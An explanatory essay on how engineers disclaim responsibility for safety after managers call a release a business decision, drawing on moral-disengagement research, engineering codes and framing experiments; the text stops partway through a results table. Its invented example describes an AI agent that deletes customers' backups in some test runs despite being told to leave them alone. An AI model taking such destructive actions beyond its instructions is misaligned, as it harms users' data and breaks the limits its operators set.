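# How engineers disclaim responsibility for safety once leaders label a choice commercial

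## What handing off responsibility means, and how it happens

Engineers who work on products that can hurt people usually both build the product and report what might go wrong with it. They seldom decide alone whether to ship it. Companies give that decision to managers because it involves cost, schedule and competitors as well as danger. An engineer hands off responsibility when they stop seeing themselves as answerable for a safety outcome because the decision now belongs to someone else. Psychologists, business ethicists and philosophers have studied parts of this process under different names, mostly with industries other than AI in mind.

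Moral responsibility means being open to justified praise or blame for an outcome, whatever one's position in the organisation. Accountability is a formal duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice, such as approving a launch. A manager can take over a decision right with one sentence in a meeting, and accountability normally goes with it. This does not settle whether the engineer loses any moral responsibility.

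In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2010) separates nine senses of "responsible" that are easy to confuse, including holding an office, having a set of tasks, being liable for harm and owing an explanation. One person can hold the office while another keeps the tasks and still has to explain how they did them. Davis criticizes engineers who point to "the organization" as if its structure settled who is responsible. People also become responsible by taking responsibility on, and engineers as a profession have taken on a good deal.

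### An invented case

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab continues training it or releases it.

Suppose an engineer at such a lab tests the model as an agent on a customer's servers, with instructions to leave the backups alone. It deletes them in 3 of 200 runs, a failure rate of 1.5%, although with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 4.3%. If customers start 100,000 such jobs a day, they would lose 1,500 backups daily at the 1.5% rate. The lab's safety framework has no rule for this test. The engineer writes up the result and asks for two more weeks. The product manager answers that the release date is a business call and that the model ships on Tuesday. The engineer enters "risk accepted by product" in the risk register,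 closes the ticket and starts on the next test.

Nobody in this story lies or breaks a rule. Five things happen in it:

1. The engineer raises a concern.
2. A leader classes the question as commercial.
3. The decision right moves to the leader, or the leader makes plain who held it all along.
4. The engineer stops owning the outcome.
5. Nobody records the objection or takes it higher.

The reclassification is easy to miss because the manager was right that release dates are a business matter. But the engineer had asked about deleted backups, and the manager answered about the release date.

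Labs leave room for engineers to hand off responsibility. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. With no agreed number to compare 1.5% against, somebody has to judge whether it is an acceptable risk, meaning a level of danger that someone with the authority to decide has chosen to tolerate. Sometimes published policy gives that judgement to the business side. The same review describes a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA with five risk levels, in which the fourth needs a business unit leader's approval and only the fifth needs an independent committee's. So a leader may be fully entitled to make the decision. It becomes a handoff when the engineer stops taking responsibility for safety.

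A risk register normally lists each risk with its priority, its owner and a plan for reducing it. The ticket's wording, "Risk accepted by product", gives a department where the owner should be, and no plan. It also leaves out the failure rate, so a later reader could not tell what level of danger the department had agreed to, or whether anyone there had thought about it.

### Three things that resemble a handoff

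An engineer who goes quiet after a manager's decision may have handed off responsibility, but there are at least three other explanations. Evidence about engineers is of little use until it is clear which of the four explanations it concerns.

In justified deference, the engineer has given the manager the facts, has good reason to think this manager is the right person to weigh them, and accepts the decision. The engineer remains responsible for the quality of those facts. An engineer who is overruled after recording their dissent leaves the argument on file, in their own words, where a successor or an investigator can find it. An engineer who stays silent out of fear, to protect a job, a visa or a bonus, still believes that the release is wrong and that they ought to say so.

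| | Does the engineer still feel answerable? | What is in the file? | What would make the engineer speak up again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | No | A bare note of acceptance, or nothing | A clear statement that the outcome is still partly theirs |
| Justified deference | Yes, for the facts and for reporting changes | The concern, the evidence, a named decision-maker | New facts |
| Overruled after recorded dissent | Yes | The objection and the decision against it | The engineer has already spoken and can add to the record |
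| Silence from fear | Yes | Usually nothing | Protection from retaliation |

An engineer's response to a worse test result can distinguish these cases. Suppose next week's build fails in 30 of 200 runs. The engineer who deferred goes back to the manager, because the manager agreed to a 1.5% failure rate and it is now 15%. The engineer who was overruled adds a line to the objection. The frightened engineer notices the change and says nothing. The engineer who handed off responsibility leaves the risk register unchanged because the product team has already accepted the risk.

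The table also shows that handing off responsibility and staying silent out of fear can leave identical records, so an accident investigator working from documents may be unable to tell which happened. Only the engineer's own account can distinguish them, and engineers have reasons to misstate their motives in either direction. "I was afraid" can sound better than "I stopped thinking about it", but it can sound much worse to a former employer's lawyers. One motive can also give way to the other over time, as when an engineer who kept quiet out of fear in March has persuaded themselves by June that the question was never theirs.

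### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement explains how a conscientious person can let go of responsibility for an outcome. People normally keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they violate them. But Bandura (2002) argued in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that this self-censure works only when something activates it, and that people have many ways to keep it inactive. They can redescribe the act, or change how they view their own part in it, the harm it does, or its victims. As a result, people with identical standards can behave quite differently.

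Displacement of responsibility is the mechanism closest to the invented case. A person sees their own act as the doing of the authority who ordered or approved it, and so avoids self-reproach. In Bandura's account, people will do things they would normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects, and they are more likely to do so the more legitimate and the closer the authority is. In the lab, engineers should therefore hand off responsibility more often when a respected manager is in the same room than when a memo comes from a distant office, and more often when the manager adds "this is on me."

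Bandura then makes two qualifications that suit office life better than the basic idea does. The first is that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept responsibility so openly. They prefer hints, and they avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them. The product manager who calls the date a business call has not promised to answer for the backups, so the engineer may be handing responsibility to someone who never accepted it. The second is that a person who disowned all responsibility would be useless as an employee, because they would work only when told to. Bandura therefore distinguishes a strong sense of duty to one's superiors from answerability for the effects of one's acts, and observes that the best functionaries feel the first but not the second. This describes the engineer at the ticket rather well, who can be thorough, punctual and already on the next test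 while still having handed off responsibility.

Responsibility can diffuse without a boss, when people feel less responsible because many of them contributed, whether through division of labour, group decisions or the anonymity of acting together. Each task looks harmless on its own, and people's attention shifts from the purpose of the work to its details. If diffusion explains the handoffs, they should become more common as more teams sign the same release, and less common where one named person must answer for a defined part of it.

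Euphemistic labelling makes an act look different by describing it in different words. Bandura's examples include the nuclear industry's term "energetic disassembly" for an explosion. He also points to passive sentences with no agent, which make an act appear to be the work of nameless forces. "Risk accepted by product" is similar, though it names a department as the agent. If Bandura's account is right, changing the label should change what people do even when the facts stay the same.

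Most of Bandura's cases are massacres, executions, terrorism and war. An engineer closing a ticket about a 1.5% failure rate doesn't have to overcome a horror of killing. The mechanisms may therefore matter less in product decisions, because there is less self-censure to switch off, or much weaker versions of them may be enough. Bandura does not say which. But he holds that harm restrains people less when it is remote and they cannot see the victims. That is one reason to expect the mechanisms in software, since an engineer at a frontier lab will probably never meet the customer who lost the backups.

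### Ethical fading and ethical blindness

Displacement supposes that the engineer sees a moral question and gives it to somebody else. Other research holds that people can stop noticing the question. In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued that people deceive themselves into believing they have kept to their principles while acting in their own interest, and that the ethical side of the decision fades as they do so. They described the "moral colors" of a decision bleaching out (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2017). They named four contributing factors: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small decisions, mistakes about who or what caused an outcome, and the limits of seeing a situation from one's own position.

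A person in a business frame sees a decision mainly as a commercial one, while a person in an ethical frame sees it mainly as a moral one. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) argues that if ethical considerations are missing from the frame at the moment of choice, they do not affect the choice, however much the person values them in general. Other concerns, tied to the immediate goal, have obscured them. Leaders sometimes ask for the change of frame explicitly. Before the Challenger launch, a Morton Thiokol executive told a colleague to put on his "management hat", as the engineering textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* recounts.

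The standard example from industry is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture. Executives put dollar values on a redesign, on lawsuits and on lives, and concluded that paying off the lawsuits would cost less. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, the writers suspect that few of those executives thought they were making an unethical choice, because they saw it as purely a business decision. Nobody measured what the executives were thinking, but Dennis Gioia, who had a part in the case at Ford, provides somewhat better evidence. He later asked himself in print why he had not seen the case's gravity and its "ethical overtones".

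*Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) includes Gioia's question and defines the idea more exactly. Ethical blindness is a decision-maker's temporary inability to see the ethical dimension of a decision. The person departs from their own values without noticing and is likely to return to them when the situation changes. The cause is rigid framing. People can use only one frame at a time, much as they see either the vase or the two faces in the well-known drawing, and ethical blindness arises when they cannot switch. Pressure from the organisation, the deadline or the wider industry can make a frame more rigid if it reinforces the frame, or less rigid if it works against it. The theory includes some criticism of business schools, but it applies more widely, since an ethical frame can also be too rigid.

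Palazzo and colleagues pay more attention to time than the other theorists do. They borrow a finding from the study of perception that most people can tell a 30-gram weight from a 40-gram one by hand, but not a 930-gram weight from a 940-gram one, because the smallest difference they notice depends on the starting weight. Conduct may drift in the same way. If the lab shipped its previous model with 2 failures in 200, it might ship this one with 3 and the next with 5, because each team compares its result with the last release rather than with zero. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, likewise treats fading as a slow, cumulative process in an organisation's routines rather than as a single lapse.

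Fading is harder to demonstrate than displacement because it is the absence of a thought. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that they are reinterpreting older results. For example, negotiators lie more for a prize of $100 than for one of $1. This is usually explained as calculation, but Rees and colleagues propose fading as an alternative. Their own illustration is also ambiguous. They quote a trader who knew that the steady gains of Bernard Madoff's fund were statistically impossible and who described stopping himself from wondering about it, which means he had noticed something.

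On their account, people think about how they ought to act before and after a decision, but about what is practical while making it. As a result, they both predict and remember behaving better than they do. If this is right, a survey asking engineers whether they would object to an unsafe release will overstate how many do. People who have left a company should also be more troubled by their part in its decisions than they were at the time, because the blindness lifts when the context changes.

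### Telling fading from displacement

Fading and displacement look the same in the ticket, but they differ in what the engineer was thinking when they closed it. Asked about it a month after the backups vanished, the engineer might say, "It never struck me as a safety issue, we were talking about the date," which is fading, or "I knew it was bad, but it was product's decision," which is displacement.

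A checklist item about who could be harmed may help an engineer who has stopped thinking about harm, but it will do little for one who sees the harm clearly and believes the manager is responsible for it. That engineer needs to know that they are still partly responsible, for instance because their name is on a specific judgement about the failure rate.

The manager's sentence can have either effect, because "business" reframes the choice and "call", from someone with the rank to make it, gives the choice a new owner. Which effect dominates probably depends on how often the engineer has heard the sentence. In the invented case, the engineer had just asked for two weeks to deal with a safety question, so they plainly saw it, and it would be odd if they stopped seeing it within one conversation. Displacement is therefore the more natural reading of a first episode. Later episodes may follow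 the pattern Palazzo and colleagues describe, in which people first sense that something is wrong, feel less tension with repetition, and eventually stop noticing, so that by the tenth release the engineer may no longer ask for the two weeks.

The two theories overlap when people mistake who caused an act. Tenbrunsel and Messick say such mistakes contribute to ethical fading, and *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) links them to a readiness to believe that someone else caused an act when the act has unpleasant associations. That is close to displacement, except that the person really does misperceive who did what. Some real cases will therefore be hard to classify.

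Palazzo and colleagues argue that people who fail to see that a decision is an ethical one are still responsible for it, because they helped construct the view that hid its ethical side. They also hold responsible the people who built the context. In the invented case, that includes the manager who framed the decision.

### The problem of many hands

Psychology can explain why the engineer feels less responsible, but not whether that feeling is correct. The political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed the moral question in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he described the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, which is a feeling among the contributors, this is a difficulty for whoever has to judge them, and it would remain even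 if every contributor felt guilty. Thompson rejected the two customary solutions, assigning responsibility by rank (as "Risk accepted by product" does) and spreading it over the whole group, because both distort what individuals did.

His alternative is to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, went on to show that these questions weaken the familiar excuses. The excuse "if I hadn't closed the ticket, someone else would have" would also clear anyone else who closed it, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of options, which still leaves the question of what they did within it.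 Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

The engineer in the invented case could not have stopped the release, but they could have written down the objection, named the manager who overruled it and sent both to whoever administers the safety framework. If we describe outcomes narrowly, as Thompson advises, the engineer is partly responsible for nobody above the product manager hearing about 3 failures in 200, but not for the decision to ship on Tuesday.

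Engineers can be blamed for failing to escalate a danger even if their silence causes nothing, and their silence may also be a cause of the harm. Davis's example of a drowning child supports both points. A passer-by who could easily save the child but walks on has caused nothing, since the child would have drowned if the passer-by had been elsewhere, but people still blame her. A lifeguard's inaction is also a cause, because if he had not been on duty, another lifeguard would have been. An engineer whose job is to test for danger resembles the lifeguard, because the lab would presumably otherwise have given the post to someone who might have spoken up.

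The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem of many hands. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different features of an outcome, and there is a responsibility void when several people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Fragmentation is tolerable because the engineer answers for the test and the manager for the date, and an investigator can question each about their share. A void may arise when the engineer assumes that the manager has weighed the 1.5%, while the manager assumes that the engineer would have objected more strongly if it mattered. By Thompson's criteria, this is seldom a true void, because a manager who never asked what the number meant was probably negligent.

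Even so, an organisation can do more harm than its members did individually, and Thompson concedes that blame for individual acts cannot then account for all of it. He argues that anyone who has the knowledge and power to repair a defective structure but doesn't may be responsible for what follows from it. At the invented lab, that would include whoever maintains a risk register that allows a department to be listed as a risk's owner.

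## When a safety choice is properly management's to make

The product manager in the invented case may have been right to ship. Two more weeks of testing would cost money and delay a useful product, and no amount of testing would bring the failure rate to zero. An engineer who accepts the manager's answer may therefore have good reason to defer.

### The argument for deferring

An engineer can estimate that an agent deletes backups in 1.5% of runs. Whether 1.5% is too much also depends on what a fix would cost, what the law permits and how much risk people would accept for a cheaper or earlier product. Engineers have no special authority on those matters. The civil engineer and writer Samuel Florman returned to this point in several books. In *Sampler*, a collection of extracts from them, he observes that redundant safety features are expensive rather than difficult to design. He adds that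 engineers would have an easier time if the public asked for safety whatever the cost, but the public doesn't.

Florman also distrusted relying on engineers to be brave, writing that a system that depends on heroism is neither stable nor efficient. Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, describe his alternative as government regulation, in which the public decides through its laws how much safety it wants and engineers build to that standard.

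Another argument for deference is practical, since a company needs someone whose decision is final. Suppose that any of 40 engineers could stop a release, and that each wrongly objects to one safe release in 20. If their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 87% of safe releases.

But Florman's argument shows only that engineers lack special authority over acceptable risk, not that product managers have it. A product manager represents the public no better than an engineer does, and usually has a release target to meet. The manager has the strongest claim to decide when choosing within a regulator's limit, or when the people who bear the risk know about it and have agreed to it.

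In *Competitive Materials*, the ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of a city that had ordered a second set of plans with lower performance standards, apparently to save money. The board found nothing to prohibit this so long as the client wanted the change or knew its consequences. The invented lab's customers are in a worse position than the city because nobody has told them about the 1.5% failure rate, so they can't agree to it.

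### What the professional codes require

Engineering codes used to ask for "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public. According to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*, almost all the American engineering societies strengthened this wording in the mid-1970s to make public safety "paramount". That word now appears in the codes of NSPE, the electrical and electronics engineers' institute IEEE, and the computing society ACM (2018).

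| Code | On the public | When a manager overrules the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE, revised 2019 | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | If life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" |
| IEEE, revised 2020 | The same words as NSPE | No specific clause, but a general duty to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" |
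| ACM, adopted 2018 | "The public good is the paramount consideration" | If leaders do not act on a risk, whistleblowing "may be necessary" |

None of these codes gives the engineer the final word on a release. Under the NSPE clause, others can overrule the engineer, who must then notify the right people, but the model can still ship. The clause covers property as well as life, so it would probably apply to deleted backups.

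Calling public safety "paramount" ranks it above the employer's interests but does not settle how much safety is enough. If even the smallest reduction in risk justified any cost, nobody would finish a bridge. Patrick Little, Darin Barney and Richard Hink, in an essay reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), treat living up to the codes as a matter of political judgment. That again raises Florman's question of whose judgment it should be.

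ACM's code is the most relevant to the invented case. Under it, members should take "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning systems, and where nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it. Managers must explicitly consider the public good when they evaluate a deployment, so a manager who belongs to ACM can't drop the backups from consideration by calling the release a business matter. The code also includes a caution for the engineer: "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

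Few people file complaints over these duties. The ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints under its code each year, according to Communications of the ACM, and 2 to 5 of them are within scope and supported well enough to investigate. AI developers generally don't need a licence, so most have none that could be revoked for a violation. According to Cleveland State University's textbook chapter, the codes still apply to engineers who never joined a society, because the societies only write down responsibilities that engineers already have. On that view, a code is evidence of what an engineer's duties are, and an engineer can argue that it is wrong.

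### Sorting engineering decisions from management decisions

The textbook *Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, gives a test for who should decide. A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that engineering practice should at least govern, because it either needs technical expertise or falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially those that protect public health and safety.

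A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should govern, because it concerns the organisation's well-being: its costs, schedule, marketing or staff morale. It also must not force engineers into unacceptable compromises with their own technical or ethical standards.

The colour of the agent's control panel is usually management's choice, because it affects sales and branding and doesn't require engineers to compromise on anything. But if the stop button is the same grey as everything around it, and testers take four seconds longer to find it while the agent is deleting files, engineers should have a say in its colour.

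Management may also choose the delivery date, as long as the lab can first finish the tests it has committed to. Moving a launch from Friday to Tuesday then affects only revenue and overtime. If an earlier date means dropping a test, choosing it is also a decision about testing, which engineers should make.

The release with a known failure rate doesn't fit either category. The estimate, including its margin of error, is an engineering matter, and no manager is entitled to round it down to zero. But the decision to tolerate that rate meets part of both definitions, because it concerns cost and schedule and also falls under the codes. Whether the decision belongs to the manager therefore depends on the condition about unacceptable compromises. Applying that condition requires knowing whether the risk is unacceptable, which is what the manager and the engineer disagree about.

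Most safety choices are like this. Suppose the two-week delay would cost the lab $2 million and let the engineers fix the fault completely. At 1,500 lost backups a day, shipping on Tuesday means losing 21,000 backups over those two weeks. The manager who ships has decided, knowingly or not, that preventing each loss is worth less than about $95. That may be reasonable for a customer with three other copies and absurd for a clinic with none. Neither the engineer nor the manager is an expert on what a backup is worth, but the lab could ask its customers.

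Engineers make the same trade-offs in their own work. According to a National Academies volume, cost and profit are as central to engineering as knowledge of the physical world, though this does not mean that engineers and managers have the same values. In one NSPE case, a client would not pay for the full-time site representative that the engineer considered necessary on a dangerous construction project. The engineer went ahead anyway, and the ethics board ruled this unethical. It presumed that the engineer had already weighed the representative's cost against the benefits. The board thus trusted an engineer to do the kind of weighing that Florman says engineers have no special authority to do.

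The two rulings are consistent if they depend on what the client was saving money on, which was performance for the city and a precaution against serious danger for the construction client. This distinction helps with clear cases, but it helps less with a lost backup, which falls somewhere between a worn road surface and a collapsed trench.

Giving engineers the whole decision wouldn't remove the difficulty, because their idea of acceptable risk can drift too, as Lynch and Kline argue, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The test from Harris and his co-authors works better for dividing a decision than for assigning all of it to someone. Engineers should control the estimate and any claim the company makes about it. Managers can make the trade-off within a limit, preferably one that the lab set before anyone knew the result or had a particular date in mind.

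### Whether a business decision can lack moral content

When the product manager calls the date a business decision, the engineer may take that to mean it isn't a moral question. In *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory* (1994), the business ethicist R. Edward Freeman rejected the assumption behind this, which he named the separation thesis. The thesis holds that "x is a business decision" has no moral content and "x is a moral decision" has no business content. Freeman argued that one can ask of almost any business decision who gains from it, who is harmed and whose rights it affects, and that calling it a business decision doesn't answer those questions.

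Critics replied that the thesis is too vague to reject as a whole. In *Understanding the Separation Thesis* (2008), the philosopher Joakim Sandberg pointed out that people use the name for several claims, and that one could be true while another is false. The thesis might concern what the words mean, how people in business think, or which standards ought to apply to them.

There is some evidence that people think about business and ethics separately. In a preliminary test for Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann's *It's Just Business* (2021), people in a business frame discussed costs and benefits more than people in an ethical frame, and concern for others less. But evidence of this habit doesn't show that the decisions themselves are separable, and if anything it makes the habit more worrying.

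Another objection is that Freeman's position might make it impossible to describe a business without judging it. Abela and Shea (2015) argued that one can avoid the separation thesis and still distinguish statements of fact from statements of value. The engineer needs that distinction. A cautious engineer and an impatient manager can both accept as fact that "the agent deleted backups in 3 of 200 runs", even if they disagree about what the lab should do about it.

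Freeman seems to be right about the manager's sentence. A decision to ship an agent that will delete strangers' files has moral content whatever it is called. That doesn't settle who should make it, because managers often have the right to make morally serious decisions, as hospital administrators do when they set a budget. The engineer can accept that the decision belongs to the manager without agreeing that it is only about business.

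### Whether a role can excuse what a person does in it

The engineer might say that a tester's job is only to test, that the decision belongs to managers, and that staying within one's role is no fault. Roles do create duties. Cleveland State University's chapter compares an engineer who puts the company's finances above public welfare to a doctor who puts the hospital's finances above a patient's health. Philosophers disagree more about whether a role can also remove duties, so that someone may do at work what would otherwise be wrong.

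The defence lawyer is the usual example in favour of letting a role excuse an act. Lawyers may argue for clients they believe to be guilty, because a prosecutor argues the other side and a court decides. The philosopher David Luban examined this excuse in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) and accepted it only when the institution does enough good, the institution needs the role, the role needs the duty, and the duty requires the particular act.

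The engineer can satisfy most of these steps. A company that makes useful software may reasonably separate testing from release decisions, and this works only if testers accept decisions they dislike. But the tester's role doesn't require the engineer to write a risk register entry that omits the failure rate, or to stay silent when the rate gets worse. The role justifies accepting the decision, but little else that the engineer did.

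Arthur Applbaum is more sceptical. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) he considers Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who had the king killed. Sanson could claim that he did his job faithfully under both. Applbaum replies that giving an act a new description doesn't make the old one false. An execution is still a killing, and the executioner needs a reason for the killing as well as for doing the job well. Likewise, the product manager who made a business decision also chose to put customers' files at risk.

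The comparison with lawyers suggests a further limit. A lawyer can be one-sided because someone else presents the other side. A product manager who concentrates on the release date has a similar excuse only while an engineer keeps arguing for safety. An engineer who drops the subject out of respect for the manager's role therefore weakens the manager's excuse as well as their own.

### What an engineer owes after being overruled

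If the manager had the right to decide, the engineer doesn't have to keep fighting the decision. The engineer must still provide accurate facts and record their disagreement, and must sometimes escalate or, in extreme cases, refuse. Some of these duties are much riskier for the engineer than others, which matters because junior staff have the least money, reputation and job security to protect them.

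NSPE's code requires engineers to be objective and truthful in their reports, to include all relevant information and to date it. For the hypothetical engineer, that means giving the manager all the numbers from the test, and new ones if a later build does worse. This seems reasonable to ask even of a junior tester, since the lab hired them to produce these numbers. They can also state which conditions they didn't test, though they can't be expected to foresee every harm.

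An engineer can record dissent in a few sentences that give the result, what the engineer recommended, who decided otherwise and when. The IEEE ethics committee once drew up guidelines for dissenting engineers, and the teaching page *Ethical Dissent* reproduces some of them with comments. They recommend keeping arguments impersonal. They also recommend starting records early, because people distrust documents reconstructed from memory. The page's main example is Margaret Goodearl, who reported problems with chip testing at Hughes Aircraft. Her notebook was crucial in the court case that followed, although the court also had to consider whether she had reconstructed parts of it.

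Even a polite objection can mark a new employee as difficult, and Goodearl's colleagues came to see her as disgruntled. A short factual entry in the ordinary ticket keeps this risk small. A team can reduce it further by asking every reviewer for a recommendation, so that a written "no" is a routine answer instead of an accusation.

Escalating a concern is harder. Online Ethics Center's *Strategies for Communicating Ethics for Engineers* (2021) suggests that the engineer first ask the manager to bring in someone more senior, or ask whether the manager would mind the engineer talking to someone else, but notes that the manager may feel threatened. It is unclear how far the engineer should go after that. In a case where a town supervisor did nothing about a danger an engineer had raised, NSPE's board wrote that no "black and white standard" applied to such cases. Confidentiality complicates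 the decision because, as the board noted in another case, the NSPE code's clause on clients' confidential information has no explicit exception for public safety.

The objection about junior staff has force here. Goodearl tried to use a dispute process through the personnel department, and her contact there reported the complaint straight to her supervisor. The Online Ethics Center also carries advice that speaking out is only one of many ways to do the right thing, and that engineers should consider the consequences for their families and colleagues. Engineers can't count on their professional society for help either. IEEE has taken its guidelines on dissent off its website, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In 2015 Walter Elden, a longstanding member, appealed to the institute in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* to resume advising and supporting its members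 on ethics.

It seems fair that the duty to escalate should grow with seniority. A junior engineer can meet it by taking the result to a senior engineer or a safety office and making sure that someone there has understood it. The senior engineer, who has more influence and can more easily find another job, is then responsible for the next step. A junior engineer who didn't check that the result had been understood would repeat the manager's mistake of assuming that somebody else had dealt with the backups.

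An engineer who refuses can lose their job. Under NSPE's code, engineers must not complete or sign plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client or employer insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. Under ACM's code, a professional's own ethical judgment is the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. According to Cleveland State University's chapter, engineers should go further and put themselves at risk for the public if necessary, as medical staff did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

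Refusing the work is too much to ask of a junior engineer over a 1.5% chance of losing a file, and it would often achieve nothing, because the lab could give the task to someone else the same day. Refusal has the most effect when a project can't proceed without a particular person's approval, as with Robert Lund's vote before the Challenger launch, and such people are rarely junior. Engineers at any level can refuse to sign a statement they know to be false. They have a duty to refuse the work itself only when grave harm is likely, the people at risk don't know about it, and those with the power to prevent it have heard the facts and done nothing.

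Lynch and Kline think engineers can have ethical responsibility without having to resist heroically, and want them to look for trouble in routine work before it requires heroism. In the invented lab, the engineer could ask for a limit on deleted backups before testing of the next model begins. A junior employee can make that request in an ordinary planning meeting, when no release date depends on the answer.

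## Experiments on business labels, roles, orders and delegation

If a manager's wording can change what an engineer feels responsible for, people randomly assigned different wording should behave differently. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments of roughly this kind. Few of the participants were engineers, and the harm was usually that a stranger got too little money. But unlike accident investigators, experimenters can change the label, the role or the person who decides while keeping the facts the same.

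### Two names for the same game

The simplest way to test a business label is to give the same game two names. Rees and colleagues describe experiments in which players were less generous in a "Wall Street" game than in a "community" game, although the payoffs were identical. *It's Just Business* cites an experiment by Batson and Moran (1999) using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players cooperated less when the researchers called the game a business transaction. This effect was weaker when the researchers first encouraged players to empathize with the other player.

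These results are good evidence that labels matter in games between two people. They are weaker evidence that a label hides the moral side of a choice, because players can also use the label to predict each other's behavior. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may expect a ruthless opponent and betray them first, knowing that this is unkind. The customers in the invented case can't betray the engineer, so a business label would have to affect the engineer in some other way.

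Deadlines may make wording matter more. In an experiment by Kern and Chugh (2009), negotiators who faced a possible loss were more likely to lie and to gather insider information than those who faced a possible gain. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the time pressure. An engineer who asks for two more weeks just before a launch is in a similar position, because time is short and the delay is easy to describe as losing the release date.

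### The pollution experiments and the 94% figure

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied choices closer to industrial decisions, such as whether a plant manager would run costly equipment to reduce toxic emissions. In the first two of their three studies, weak penalties produced less cooperation than no penalties at all. If people only weighed costs, weak penalties should not have reduced cooperation, because even a small fine makes polluting slightly more expensive. The second study suggested that cooperation fell because penalties led participants to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

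They built a two-step model on this. A penalty first signals what kind of decision people are facing, which then affects what they think about, including whether they consider the size of the penalty. A manager who sees a business decision might compare the fine with the savings and find that polluting is cheaper, while a manager who sees an ethical decision might never make the comparison. The third study supported the second step. If the model applies to AI labs, a safety framework with a trivial penalty for skipping a test could work less well than one with no penalty.

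The most quoted figures in this literature probably come from the same experiments. Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2011) used them in *Launching Into Unethical Behavior* to explain the Challenger launch. They wrote that more than 94% of people who saw a decision through an ethical frame behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw it through a business frame. The blog posts *Ethics, Risk, and Management* (2011) and *Ethics In Business* both reprinted the figures, but neither extract describes the decision or gives the number of people who made it.

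The 1999 work is the most likely source because it recorded both what participants did and how they saw the decision. According to *It's Just Business*, participants who read about possible limits on an industry's toxic gas emissions chose a description of the decision from a list. The options included "legal", "environmental" and "personal", but 96% chose "business" or "ethical".

Participants therefore chose their own frames, so we can't tell from the 94% and 44% whether a frame changed anyone's behaviour. Someone who cares about clean air will probably call the choice ethical and also run the equipment, while anyone who would rather not run it has a reason to call the choice business. Either tendency could produce a large gap between the groups even if the frame had no effect. Also, 44% of the business group still behaved ethically, so a business frame clearly doesn't rule out ethical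 behaviour.

*Ethics, Risk, and Management* raised a different objection, that spaceflight is always risky and refusing to launch isn't obviously the "ethical" decision. This limits most of the experiments described here, because researchers need a choice they can score and so use lies, unfair splits and needless pollution. There is no agreed right answer about a release with a 1.5% failure rate, and an engineer who accepts it may have weighed the matter properly.

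Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, used the pollution choice again and varied the penalty threatened if a manager was caught breaking the rules. Each of the 480 experienced participants considered either the pollution case or one about disclosing bad news to investors. The threatened penalty fell on the manager or the firm, was large or small, and either did or did not require the manager to admit fault.

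Managers who faced a personal penalty were more likely to see compliance as an ethical decision, and to comply, if they would also have to admit fault. When the penalty fell on the firm, managers saw compliance as an ethical decision more often than those who faced a personal fine alone, and having to admit fault made no difference. A personal penalty was therefore not enough to make managers see the decision as an ethical one. They may have treated a fine without an admission of fault as the price of not complying.

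This result gives mild support for naming a person instead of "product" in the risk register, provided that person must answer for the judgement and not only lose a bonus. Sooy assigned the penalties at random, which makes their effects more believable than the 94% figure. But the managers and their penalties were hypothetical. Sooy also measured participants' frames instead of assigning them, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the threat of having to admit fault changes choices than that a change of frame is the reason.

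### Assigning the frame

*It's Just Business* addressed the main weakness of the earlier work by randomly assigning people to business and ethical frames. In the first study, 219 online participants were split into four groups. Three groups each watched a different one-minute commercial from the same company, and the fourth watched nothing. The business commercial advertised a large screen for productive offices, the ethical one featured a woman using technology to help children communicate, and the general one showed people using smartphones socially.

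Everyone then played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here an imaginary $87, and the other has to accept the result. The recipient knew only that the sum was between $5 and $90, so the player dividing it could report a smaller sum and look generous while keeping most of the money.

| Group | Average understatement of the pot | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Business commercial | $15.25 | $27.54 |
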